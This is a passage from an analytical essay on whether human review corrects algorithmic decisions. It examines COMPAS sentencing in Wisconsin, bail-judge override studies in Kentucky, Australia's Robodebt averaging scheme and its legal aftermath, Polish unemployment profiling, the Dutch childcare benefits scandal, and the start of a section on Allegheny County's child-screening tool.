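- Some studies have asked whether the tool rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

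These warnings are good reasons to distrust a score, but a judge can't work out from them how to correct it. If a Black defendant scores eight out of ten, the judge can't tell from the third warning whether to treat the score as a seven, a five or still an eight.

The justices themselves knew little about COMPAS. They cited studies for and against its accuracy but said they were "not in a position to evaluate or opine" on the science. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the opinion, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. They had also refused a brief from Northpointe, a decision from which she dissented. The court expected judges to make up for the gaps in the evidence, and it did not find that COMPAS was accurate enough for sentencing in Wisconsin.

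### Can a score matter without being decisive?

The trial judge later said that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on this when it upheld the sentence. Green objects that a score has no purpose if it is not allowed to change the outcome, since a judge who would decide the same way without it does not need to see it.

The best reply is that a score can be one factor among several without deciding the outcome by itself. Suppose a judge rules out probation when the reasons against it add up to at least 10 points. She gives 4 points for the seriousness of the crime, 4 for the defendant's record and 3 for a high risk score, which makes 11. The score could never rule out probation by itself, but without it the total would be 8 and the defendant would get probation.

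That is a sensible way to use evidence, and it may be what Chief Justice Patience Roggensack meant when she wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. But it is hard to reconcile with the rule that other factors must independently support the sentence, since in the example those factors add up to only 8. The score could lawfully decide between two outcomes only if the judge could have justified either one without it. This may be common, since sentencing law usually leaves judges a range of choices. But in such cases the score changes the outcome, so the reason for allowing it can no longer be the trial judge's assurance that it changed nothing in Loomis's case.

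Green's objection is weakest for the conditions of probation. The court lets judges use scores to choose between, say, drug testing and electronic monitoring, and to find low-risk offenders to keep out of prison. Scores have an obvious purpose in these decisions. The objection is much stronger for the decision Loomis challenged. A judge may not use COMPAS to determine whether an offender goes to prison, but may use it to help assess whether he can safely stay in the community, and he will probably go to prison if the judge concludes that he can't.

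Nobody can verify what the trial judge would have done without the score, and he may not have known how much it influenced him. His statement is still plausible. The COMPAS report listed 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if it had not mentioned COMPAS. But the judge said he had used the score to corroborate his other findings, which included Loomis's criminal history. COMPAS scores are based largely on criminal history, so the score partly repeated evidence he already had, as the photo lineup did in the Detroit case.

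The Indiana Supreme Court had taken a similar position six years earlier in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). The trial judge had mentioned two scores, one for the risk of reoffending and one for substance abuse, when he sentenced a man to six years for receiving stolen property as a habitual offender. The justices held that such scores "do not replace but may inform" a judge's decision. A judge cannot treat a score as a reason for a harsher sentence or use it to set the sentence's overall length, but can use it to help decide how the offender serves the sentence, such as with treatment or supervised probation.

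The Indiana court was more enthusiastic about risk scores than Wisconsin's. It encouraged judges to use them, required no written warnings, and let judges decide how much weight to give them. But it noted that a probation officer has to make subjective judgments to produce a score, including about the offender's attitudes and family life. A judge who reviews the score is therefore partly reviewing the officer's opinion, expressed as a number.

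Neither court cited research on whether judges can tell when a score is wrong. The Indiana justices quoted a claim that such tools predict risk more accurately than officers do, which raises Bainbridge's objection to having people check a system that outperforms them.

### What judges did in Kentucky

In 2011, Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in pretrial decisions, as part of a package meant to reduce incarceration and its costs, according to The Intercept (2020). If judges had always followed the recommendations, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, the American Constitution Society (2018) reports. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%.

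So the judges were not rubber-stamping the tool. But these figures measure compliance, not accuracy, and they do not show whether the people whom judges kept in jail were dangerous. A before-and-after comparison also isolates the score's effect less well than a randomized trial, such as the one in Dane County, Wisconsin.

From June 2011, Kentucky's system recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants below a certain risk cut-off. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, isolated the effect of this recommendation by comparing defendants on either side of the cut-off, before and after that date. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, even though the algorithm's predictions had not changed, as McKay points out in *Who decides?* (2025).

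This is compatible with the small rise in releases. Albright's figure is a relative increase in decisions not to require money bail in marginal cases, whereas the four-point rise is in the release rate for all low- and moderate-risk defendants.

Albright argues that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge by reducing her liability. If someone she released commits a crime, she can say she followed the official advice. The moral crumple zone can therefore work in reverse, with blame shifting from the judge to the algorithm.

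Elections seem to have a similar effect, but toward detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for reelection were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often under public scrutiny did not noticeably improve the judges' decisions.

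Judges can also treat people with the same score differently. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright 2019) studied bail decisions in Kentucky. Research on pretrial scores has found that judges' overrides can systematically disadvantage Black defendants. Suppose the software recommends no money bail for 100 Black and 100 white defendants with identical scores. If judges override that recommendation for 30 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white ones, they create a racial gap that was not in the recommendations.

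*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a Kentucky Law Journal article that cites Albright and the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, attributes racial disparities in the state to the risk assessment tools. The tools may well contribute, since a score built on arrests can reproduce unequal policing. But in the example above, an auditor who tested only the software would find nothing wrong. She would have to compare how judges treated defendants with the same score.

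### Sixty-two judges against the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues measured whether overrides made decisions more accurate, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020 decided by 62 bail judges. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

Judges' overrides of risk scores are hard to evaluate because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. If a judge jails a man whom the software would have released, he cannot miss court or commit a crime while free, so her decision never looks wrong. Data on released defendants alone would give a distorted picture of those who were detained.

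The court's shift system assigns judges almost at random to people arrested at the same time and place, so different judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly all the low-scoring defendants, and others release fewer. The researchers extended the trend in misconduct across judges to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would be if everyone below a given score went free.

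They then compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared her choices with releasing the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. This method doesn't penalize a judge for being more lenient than the software. She does worse only if the defendants she released have worse outcomes than the algorithm's 80.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The version published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025 gives the same 90% figure in its abstract.

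The estimates also imply that if the judges had released everyone, the misconduct rate would have been 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the people they did release. This reflects badly on the judges' decisions, but releasing everyone would still have led to more incidents. For every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, of whom about 13 missed court or were arrested again. If they had released all 100, about 15 would have done so.

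The standard error on the 69% is 14 points, so the true share of judges who did worse than chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The share who beat the algorithm could be 20% or close to zero. But the differences between judges seem real, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases helped predict her performance in the second half.

The objection that the judges were pursuing some other goal is less likely to hold here than elsewhere, because the city's rules tell them to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

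A better defense of the judges is that they had little time and information. They generally decided from the written report, before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. The study therefore shows only how well judges correct a score when hurried, not after a proper hearing. But plenty of real review is hurried too, and these judges had facts that the algorithm ignored.

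Automation bias can explain at most part of the result. The recommendations influenced the judges, whose release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the advice switched from release to detain. But the judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. They used their discretion often, and most of them still made less accurate decisions than the algorithm. A court would probably consider the judges' involvement meaningful.

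### What the better judges knew

To understand the difference, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group. The high-skill group includes every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. It is therefore broader than the 10% who beat the algorithm, and some of its members probably did worse than the algorithm.

High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the software about equally often, for defendants with similar scores and similar records. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. High-skill judges did better than a model that predicted their decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, so the extra information apparently helped them, while low-skill judges did worse than a similar model of their own decisions.

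In a survey, high-skill judges put far more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources than low-skill judges did when deciding whether to set money bail. Low-skill judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Low-skill judges also became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that case was almost irrelevant to the next defendant.

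These findings support one hope behind human review, that a person can notice a relevant circumstance the software was not built to consider. A judge who knows that a defendant needs drug treatment can order it, and perhaps make him safer to release. But the same discretion lets another judge act on race or recent bad news. Only about a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm when they used their discretion. More accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so the rest were not generally giving up accuracy for fairness.

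The results apply less directly to sentencing. Angelova and colleagues cite other studies in which judges often overrode algorithms, including Stevenson's research and her study of Virginia with Jennifer Doleac. But an override at sentencing can be right even if it makes the prediction worse. Wisconsin's corrections department says a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never been violent. A judge may give him a short sentence because she thinks he deserves one. A later arrest would not prove her wrong, because sentences serve purposes besides preventing future crime, as the Supreme Court of Wisconsin recognized.

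For bail, where the goal is narrower, Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to use information as the best judges do, and constraining the least skilled if that fails. But skilled judges are hard to identify. Years of experience, political party, a law degree and the frequency of overrides did not predict skill. The only significant predictor was a background in law enforcement, and judges with that background were less likely to be in the high-skill group. A court would have to track the outcomes of each judge's decisions over hundreds of cases before it could tell whose overrides to trust.

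## What removing human checks did in Australia's Robodebt scheme

Most of those bail judges made worse decisions than the software they reviewed, so a government might decide to remove people from the process entirely. Australia's Department of Human Services did roughly that with Robodebt, a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits that ran from 2015 to November 2019. The scheme's calculation produced false debts, and the government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for them.

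Robodebt supports Green's critique only in part. He objects to laws that add human review to a faulty algorithm, whereas the Australian department removed its reviewers. The scheme is good evidence that a faulty method can do enormous harm and stay in use for years, but it can't be evidence that a reviewer's presence makes people accept such a method.

### From employers' records to tax records

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, which recipients report to Centrelink, the department's payments service. Employers report to the tax office what they paid each worker over a longer period, often the whole financial year. For years, the department had compared the two sets of figures. A difference could mean that a recipient had hidden income, or only that the figures covered different periods.

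Before Robodebt, officials treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. The overview by the Royal Commission into the scheme, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes the old process. Each year compliance officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide more specific pay records. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, part of a Senate inquiry, describes the same manual checks and the later shift to asking recipients for the records.

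For the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, the department counted 866,857 discrepancies that pointed to possible overpayments, or about 289,000 a year, so officers had time to pursue roughly one in fourteen. In 2015 the government announced a package of welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by pursuing these discrepancies. Holmes thought this estimate was optimistic, because officers had started with the worst files and had probably already recovered most of the money.

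Under the new process, a letter told the recipient to go online and explain the difference. If he didn't reply, or couldn't give details that explained it, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty. The same thing happened if he simply confirmed that the total was correct. The department left its compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

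After a limited trial, the department fully launched the online system in September 2016. It was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year.

Recipients now had to disprove the debt, using payslips that could be five years old. The department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some letters went to addresses that people had left years before. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients contacted the department, so it had reason to expect to settle most cases by averaging. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

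### How averaging created a debt

Suppose a man earns $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then loses his job. He spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits and correctly reports that he is earning nothing. His employer tells the tax office that it paid him $26,000 that year. The software divides this by 26 and assumes he earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those he spent on benefits.

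The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Assume a full payment of $490 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income between $62 and $250 and by 60 cents for each dollar above $250. These figures approximate the rules for a single adult on Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment benefit, in 2012. An income of $1,000 would reduce his payment by:

0.50 × (250 − 62) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 250) = 94 + 450 = $544

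That is more than the full payment, so the software calculates that he was entitled to nothing. Although he has no real debt, it claims back all 13 payments, or $6,370, and the penalty brings the total to $7,007.

If his employer had reported that he worked only in the first half of the year, the software would have spread the $26,000 over those 13 fortnights and found no overpayment. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Even exact dates would not help a casual worker whose hours change from week to week. Averaging is reliably accurate only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many people on benefits don't.

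### The missing official or the wrong method

The scheme's failure has two common explanations. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, says the Royal Commission's message was basically that "there should have been a human in the loop". Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, emphasize the method and the culture of ethics and accountability that institutions need if they use automation. The scheme was not technically AI, as Sun notes, and its central step was a division that anyone could do on paper.

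The table shows what each explanation implies for the man in the example by listing the debt he would face depending on who decides and what evidence they use.

| | Averaged tax data | Fortnightly pay records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An official decides | $6,370 | $0 |
| Software decides | $6,370 | $0 |

On this view, accuracy depends on having the recipient's fortnightly pay records, not on whether an official or software does the calculation. An official who divides an annual income of $26,000 by 26 gets the same wrong answer as the software, and software that had those records would get the right one.

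The department came close to testing this in 2015, when it ran a manual version of the scheme. Staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond. Most people in that year's pilots made no contact, so having staff handle their cases would not have protected them.

The court's ruling also suggests that the problem was the averaging method. Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, declared that a debt was invalid if the government relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant income. He made no exception for debts that an official had approved.

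But the first explanation is partly right. The department's software had no fortnightly pay records, and the department had relied on compliance officers to get them. When it removed the officers, it also lost the evidence that would have cleared the man in the example. Officers had occasionally used averages before Robodebt, but often after the recipient agreed that the average matched their actual earnings, and that agreement was itself a kind of evidence.

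Officers also limited how fast the department could make mistakes. At 20,000 files a year, they would have needed about five years to raise the 99,404 averaged debts, even if they had averaged every file and found a debt in each. Crootof and colleagues list this kind of delay among the benefits of human involvement, and the department lost it under Robodebt.

A proper check takes a long time. Services Australia, the department's successor, later reviewed a set of old debts. Papers it released through *LEX45328* and other requests on the freedom-of-information website Right to Know describe how its staff worked. One set gives an average of 1 hour 9 minutes to investigate a debt and another 3 hours 41 minutes to recalculate it. If each of the 20,000 weekly notices had needed that much work, the department would have needed about 2,600 full-time staff. New cases may well have been quicker than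 old ones, but the expected savings depended on not doing these checks.

The same papers show that using payslips does not guarantee a correct debt either. Of the 430 reviewed debts that involved employment income, 77% were affected by "income apportionment", a separate practice of dividing pay between benefit periods. Of the 16 recalculations staff had finished, nine reduced the debt, by an average of $351.70. Services Australia's *LEX 76259* shows that staff had instructions to recalculate such payslip-based debts when a recipient sought a review, but that the agency did not expect to reopen old debts on its own initiative.

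### What officials did when they returned

The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring people back into the process, taking on large numbers of staff through short-term contracts and labor hire companies to deal with inquiries. In a version of the scheme called Employment Income Confirmation, recipients could ask a compliance officer to help them confirm or update their income by phone, a service the department also intended for vulnerable people. Staff instructions in the *LEX45328* release made the officer responsible for ensuring that any changes to the record reflected the recipient's answers.

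That helps with a form, but it does not replace the old investigation. If the man had no payslips, an officer could record his answers perfectly and still leave him with a false debt.

Some recipients got more than this. In *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, welcomed new guidance on using the department's powers to gather information for people who could not get income records themselves. He also found the online and manual processes fairer and easier to use.

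The averaging continued, however. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report*, the government announced only on 19 November 2019 that it would stop using averaged tax data to raise debts without other proof. So the department kept using the unlawful method for more than two years after officials were back in the process. This part of Robodebt best fits Green's critique, because the department improved how people dealt with the system without fixing its fault.

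### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging income might be unlawful because officials had to consider actual fortnightly income. Policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong.

In February 2015 the Department of Human Services told ministers of the advice that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the legal changes. The version that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging, and claimed that the scheme needed no legislation and would not change how officials assessed income. Cabinet approved it. Holmes did not believe anyone closely involved could have thought the proposal no longer relied on averaging.

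Later warnings came from outside and inside the government.

| When | Warning | What the government did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Services told the minister that averaging produced inaccurate debts | Defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media |
| By 30 May 2017 | Tribunal members rejected averaging in about 29 decisions | Corrected the individual cases and kept averaging |
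| August 2018 | An outside law firm, Clayton Utz, drafted advice that averaging was not permissible | Neither finalized nor acted on the draft |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers working on a case called *Masterton* found no legal basis for averaging | Tried to end the case by recalculating the debt as zero, and took steps to get more advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, agreed that averaged data alone could not prove a debt | Settled a second case, *Amato*, and stopped relying solely on averaging |

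The tribunal decisions count against a broad reading of premise 3, that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors. The tribunal's reviewers repeatedly found the fault. Unlike the rent official, they could ask whether the evidence proved the debt and set the debt aside if it did not. But they could decide only cases brought by people who had worked out how to appeal. The government did not publish first-level tribunal decisions, which made them easier to ignore. Murphy thought the department should have either followed the decisions or appealed them, so that a court could have settled the question years earlier.

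Staff noticed problems too. Colleen Taylor, who worked in the department, tried to raise concerns internally in 2017 but, like the tribunal members, could not stop the scheme.

### How a review protected the scheme

The Ombudsman's first investigation, in 2017, comes closer to illustrating Green's premise 2, that review makes a faulty algorithm acceptable. The Department of Social Services gave the Ombudsman new legal advice that officials could use averages "as a last resort" when a recipient had not provided information. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and claimed that new legislation was no longer needed because the Department of Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the tax data.

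This was false, because the proposal had always included the opportunity to correct the data. The claim also made no legal sense, because a man's failure to answer a letter does not mean he earned $1,000 a fortnight.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported many technical problems with the system but concluded that the debts it raised were accurate given the available information, and that its rules reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited his report as proof that Robodebt was legal and appropriate whenever journalists, academics, welfare groups or opposition politicians said otherwise.

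So two safeguards helped to legitimize the scheme. The recipient's chance to respond helped officials answer the Ombudsman, whose approval then helped ministers answer other critics. Green criticizes a different kind of safeguard, rules that require an official to review the software's output before a decision is made. But in one respect the episode supports his premise better than the public trust experiments do, since it shows people in power using a review to deflect real criticism of an algorithm in use.

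It also weakens the case for some of his own remedies. The Ombudsman examined the whole system, so institutional oversight of the decision to use an algorithm can also give false assurance. In the preface to her report, quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission*, Holmes found it disheartening that the Ombudsman's office, the tribunal and two other watchdogs had not hindered the scheme at all. The Ombudsman's office failed to do so partly because officials had misled the Ombudsman.

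### Refunds and two settlements

When *Amato* was close to judgment, the government agreed on 27 November 2019 to a Federal Court declaration that the averaged debt was invalid. Recipients had begun a class action eight days earlier. In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected on averaged debts and cancel the rest.

Murphy put the government's unlawful claims against about 433,000 people at $1.763 billion at least. It had recovered about $751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. According to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, the Royal Commission calculated that the scheme, which was supposed to save money, had a net cost of $565 million.

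In June 2021 Murphy approved a settlement of $112 million, including legal costs, on top of the refunds. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action got nothing from it. Their debts were based largely on payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied, often in response to a Robodebt letter, and Murphy thought they would probably lose at trial. The government could therefore keep money it had claimed using evidence of people's income, even when the faulty system had prompted the inquiry.

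Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought incompetence was a more likely explanation than conspiracy. The Royal Commission, which a new government set up in August 2022, then released thousands of documents that the claimants had not seen. Two of the claimants sought to appeal against the settlement, and mediation in July 2025 led to a new settlement.

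Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the main 2021 orders and approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to $548.5 million, including up to $475 million in compensation, in addition to the earlier $112 million. Most people who lost money to an averaged debt can take a fixed $1,750 without further evidence. Others can get $1,000 if they show that the claim against them caused a loss. Anyone in these groups can ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a larger payment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death. The administrators expect to finish paying individually assessed claims by the end of July 2028.

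The new settlement includes a claim of misfeasance in public office. At trial, the claimants would have had to prove that officials knew of, or were recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of their conduct and the likely harm. The parties settled, so no court decided the claim. But Beach wrote that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, "it certainly became clear by 2017".

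### Who answered for the scheme

Robodebt had few reviewers who could take the blame as a moral crumple zone, so investigators concentrated on the people who had designed and defended the scheme. The Royal Commission referred six of them to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It reconsidered after more than 1,200 complaints and a finding that its head should have stepped aside because of a close association with one of the six.

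The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported its findings, made on the balance of probabilities, in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, engaged in corrupt conduct in 2015 by intentionally misleading Department of Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of the Department of Human Services.

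The investigators did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions from the investigation cannot be used in a criminal case and the remaining evidence was too weak. A separate public service inquiry had ended in 2024 with fines and demotions but no dismissals.

Removing human reviewers does not by itself make an agency's leaders answerable. In Robodebt, responsibility eventually reached senior officials, a higher level than in Detroit. But this took 11 years from the Cabinet submission, a change of government and a Royal Commission that received more than 958,000 documents, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

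### What the Royal Commission recommended on automation

Two of the 57 recommendations made by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal directly with automated decisions. In the first, the Commission asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. People affected should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language on their websites how an automated process works, and independent experts should be able to examine its business rules and algorithms. In the second, the Commission asks the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical soundness, fairness, bias and ease of use.

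Both recommendations address the method itself, and neither requires an official to approve each decision, so Sun's summary does not fit them well. An expert who read Robodebt's rules in 2016 would have seen that the software spread a year's income over 26 fortnights, and could have worked out how this would affect someone employed for only half the year.

Several other recommendations address failures that a reviewer of individual debts could not have fixed. Holmes wanted budget proposals to state whether they need new legislation and to include any legal advice on that question. She also recommended publishing important first-level tribunal decisions on social security, legally requiring officials to assist the Ombudsman, and giving frontline staff a way to report problems and get a response from managers.

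Services Australia says the government accepted 56 recommendations, fully or in principle, in November 2023. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that by March 2026 the government had implemented those on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The government could satisfy the recommendations for a legal framework and an auditor for automation by considering both, even if it then rejected them. The recommendations for a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations and open business rules are firmer because they apply wherever the government automates decisions.

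## Welfare systems in which caseworkers kept the final say

Job centers in Poland, the Dutch tax administration and a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania used algorithms to sort people but left the final say to staff, whereas Australia's welfare department took officials out of most Robodebt decisions. Polish clerks almost never departed from the algorithm. The Pennsylvania workers often overrode theirs, and did so more often when it was wrong.

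| | Poland | Netherlands | Allegheny County, Pennsylvania |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the algorithm produced | One of three categories of help | A risk score that selected benefit applications for checking | A risk score from 1 to 20, with a label on the most serious calls |
| What the worker saw | The category, after interviewing the person | The application, reportedly without reasons for the score | The score, the call and the county's records |
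| Time | Often too little | Unknown | Enough to look through the records |
| Authority to disagree | Yes, with a detailed justification | Yes, but harsh rules governed repayment | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for labeled calls |
| How often workers disagreed | Under 1% of cases early on, under 4% later | Unknown | 34% of labeled calls |
| How often they caught errors | Unknown | Unknown | 43% of wrong labels |

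### Polish clerks and the three profiles

From 2014, Polish job centers had to put every unemployed person into one of three groups, called profiles. Profile I was for people who could probably find work with little help. People in profile II could apply for most of what a job center offered, such as training and subsidized jobs. Profile III was for people with serious difficulties like chronic illness or addiction, and in practice it offered them very little, so a wrong profile could shut someone out of training. About 30% of the unemployed were put in profile III, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

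A clerk completed a 24-item questionnaire, taking eight answers from existing records and the rest from an interview. The software assigned points to the answers, combined them into two scores (how far the person was from the labor market and how ready they were to enter it) and recommended a profile. As with Austria's employment algorithm, the recommendation was officially only advice.

Early statistics suggest that clerks changed the computer's profile in just under 1% of cases, and later research put the share below 4%. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They had to give reasons for changing a profile but not for accepting one.

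These rates understate the clerks' influence, because a clerk could also change the result by changing the answers. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 possible answers. A clerk who thought profile III was wrong for a single mother might pick an answer that moved her to profile II, and he would be recorded as agreeing with the software. Some clerks did use the questionnaire this way, although in many offices clerks effectively left the decision to the computer. A low override rate can therefore occur with real discretion as well as with token review.

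Nobody can calculate how often these clerks caught the algorithm's errors, because there was no correct profile to compare theirs with. The statute required only that the help be appropriate to the person's needs. The labor ministry tuned the formula so that about 20% of people would land in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III, and later changed the targets to 15%, 70% and 15%. It estimated that this change would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people, so a single adjustment by the ministry could change more profiles than all the clerks' overrides.

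The formula had other faults that no clerk could have found by studying a file. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the data were unreliable, that the ministry had misapplied a psychometric model, and that it had fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of to its analyses. The ministry also kept the scoring rules secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained them after a court case.

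Poland offers some support for the charge that such systems gain acceptance they have not earned. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that officials presented profiling as progressive, technical and scientific, which created a "smokescreen" for a change in the social rights of the unemployed. On that account, people accepted the scheme mainly because the software looked scientific. The clerk's final say may have helped, but the argument does not depend on it.

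### Why Poland ended the scheme

Poland's human rights ombudsman challenged profiling in court and partly won in June 2018. The Constitutional Tribunal's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018) struck down the provision that let a minister, rather than parliament, decide what data job centers would collect for profiling, but it upheld the lack of a separate appeal against a profile. The ruling therefore concerned who may authorize the use of personal data, and did not find the clerks' review inadequate.

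On the same day, however, the judges wrote to parliament and the minister about other gaps in the law. In this order, published in Polish as *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (2018), they observed that the law did not settle whether a clerk could correct the computer's result. Only an internal manual allowed it. They wanted parliament to resolve this because a fully automated decision would require the GDPR's extra safeguards.

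The Polish government decided to abolish profiling and proposed June 2019 as the end date. Its reasons, published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, include a 2016 survey of 327 job centers. About 45% said that profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and 80% wanted the rules changed. Yet these offices had almost always followed the software. Since many of them did not think much of the tool, automation bias, the usual explanation for such compliance, may not explain theirs.

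In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on human oversight has focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. Her study of the Polish scheme identifies four kinds of influence on clerks: policy, the organization, their professionalism and the technology. If she is right, training clerks to resist automation bias would have achieved little while they lacked time and feared their supervisors.

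### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefits. From about 2013 it used a model to score applications by the risk that they contained errors or fraud, and officials then checked the riskiest ones by hand. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

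The officials reportedly saw that an application was flagged as high risk but not why, which would make the flag hard to check. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) distinguishes risk profiling from factual indicators about an individual. If software flags a claim because two income figures conflict, an official can ask for a payslip. But when the reason is that the applicant resembles people who made mistakes in the past, the official has no particular fact to check and can only search the whole file for something wrong.

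Even perfect checks would not have removed the discrimination. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents apply, and 10% of each group have made a mistake. The model sends officials 100 of the Dutch files and 300 of the foreign ones, chosen no better than at random within each group. Officials who judge every file correctly will find about 10 mistakes among the Dutch parents and 30 among the foreign ones, so foreign parents are three times as likely to face a demand for money. The officials could fix this only if they also saw a fair sample of the files the model had not flagged.

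The size of the demands had a different cause, the tax administration's strict reading of the law. Under that reading, a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit. If she received €9,000, should have paid €1,000 herself, and could prove only €800, the administration could reclaim all €9,000 over the €200 gap. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. An official who correctly spotted the gap without any model would have triggered the same demand.

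The administration also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare agency of fraud, regardless of each parent's risk score. Tens of thousands of parents suffered in the wider scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Not all of this harm came from the algorithm or the officials who reviewed its selections. The model helped determine whom officials suspected, and the repayment rules made that suspicion ruinous. The Dutch case is therefore strong evidence that great injustice can occur despite manual checks, but it provides little evidence about how well officials can correct a score.

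### A faulty score in Allegheny County

Workers at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending someone to investigate the family. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It estimates each child's chances of being removed from home and of being reported again, and shows the worker the highest score on a scale from 1 to 20. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the call is labeled a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

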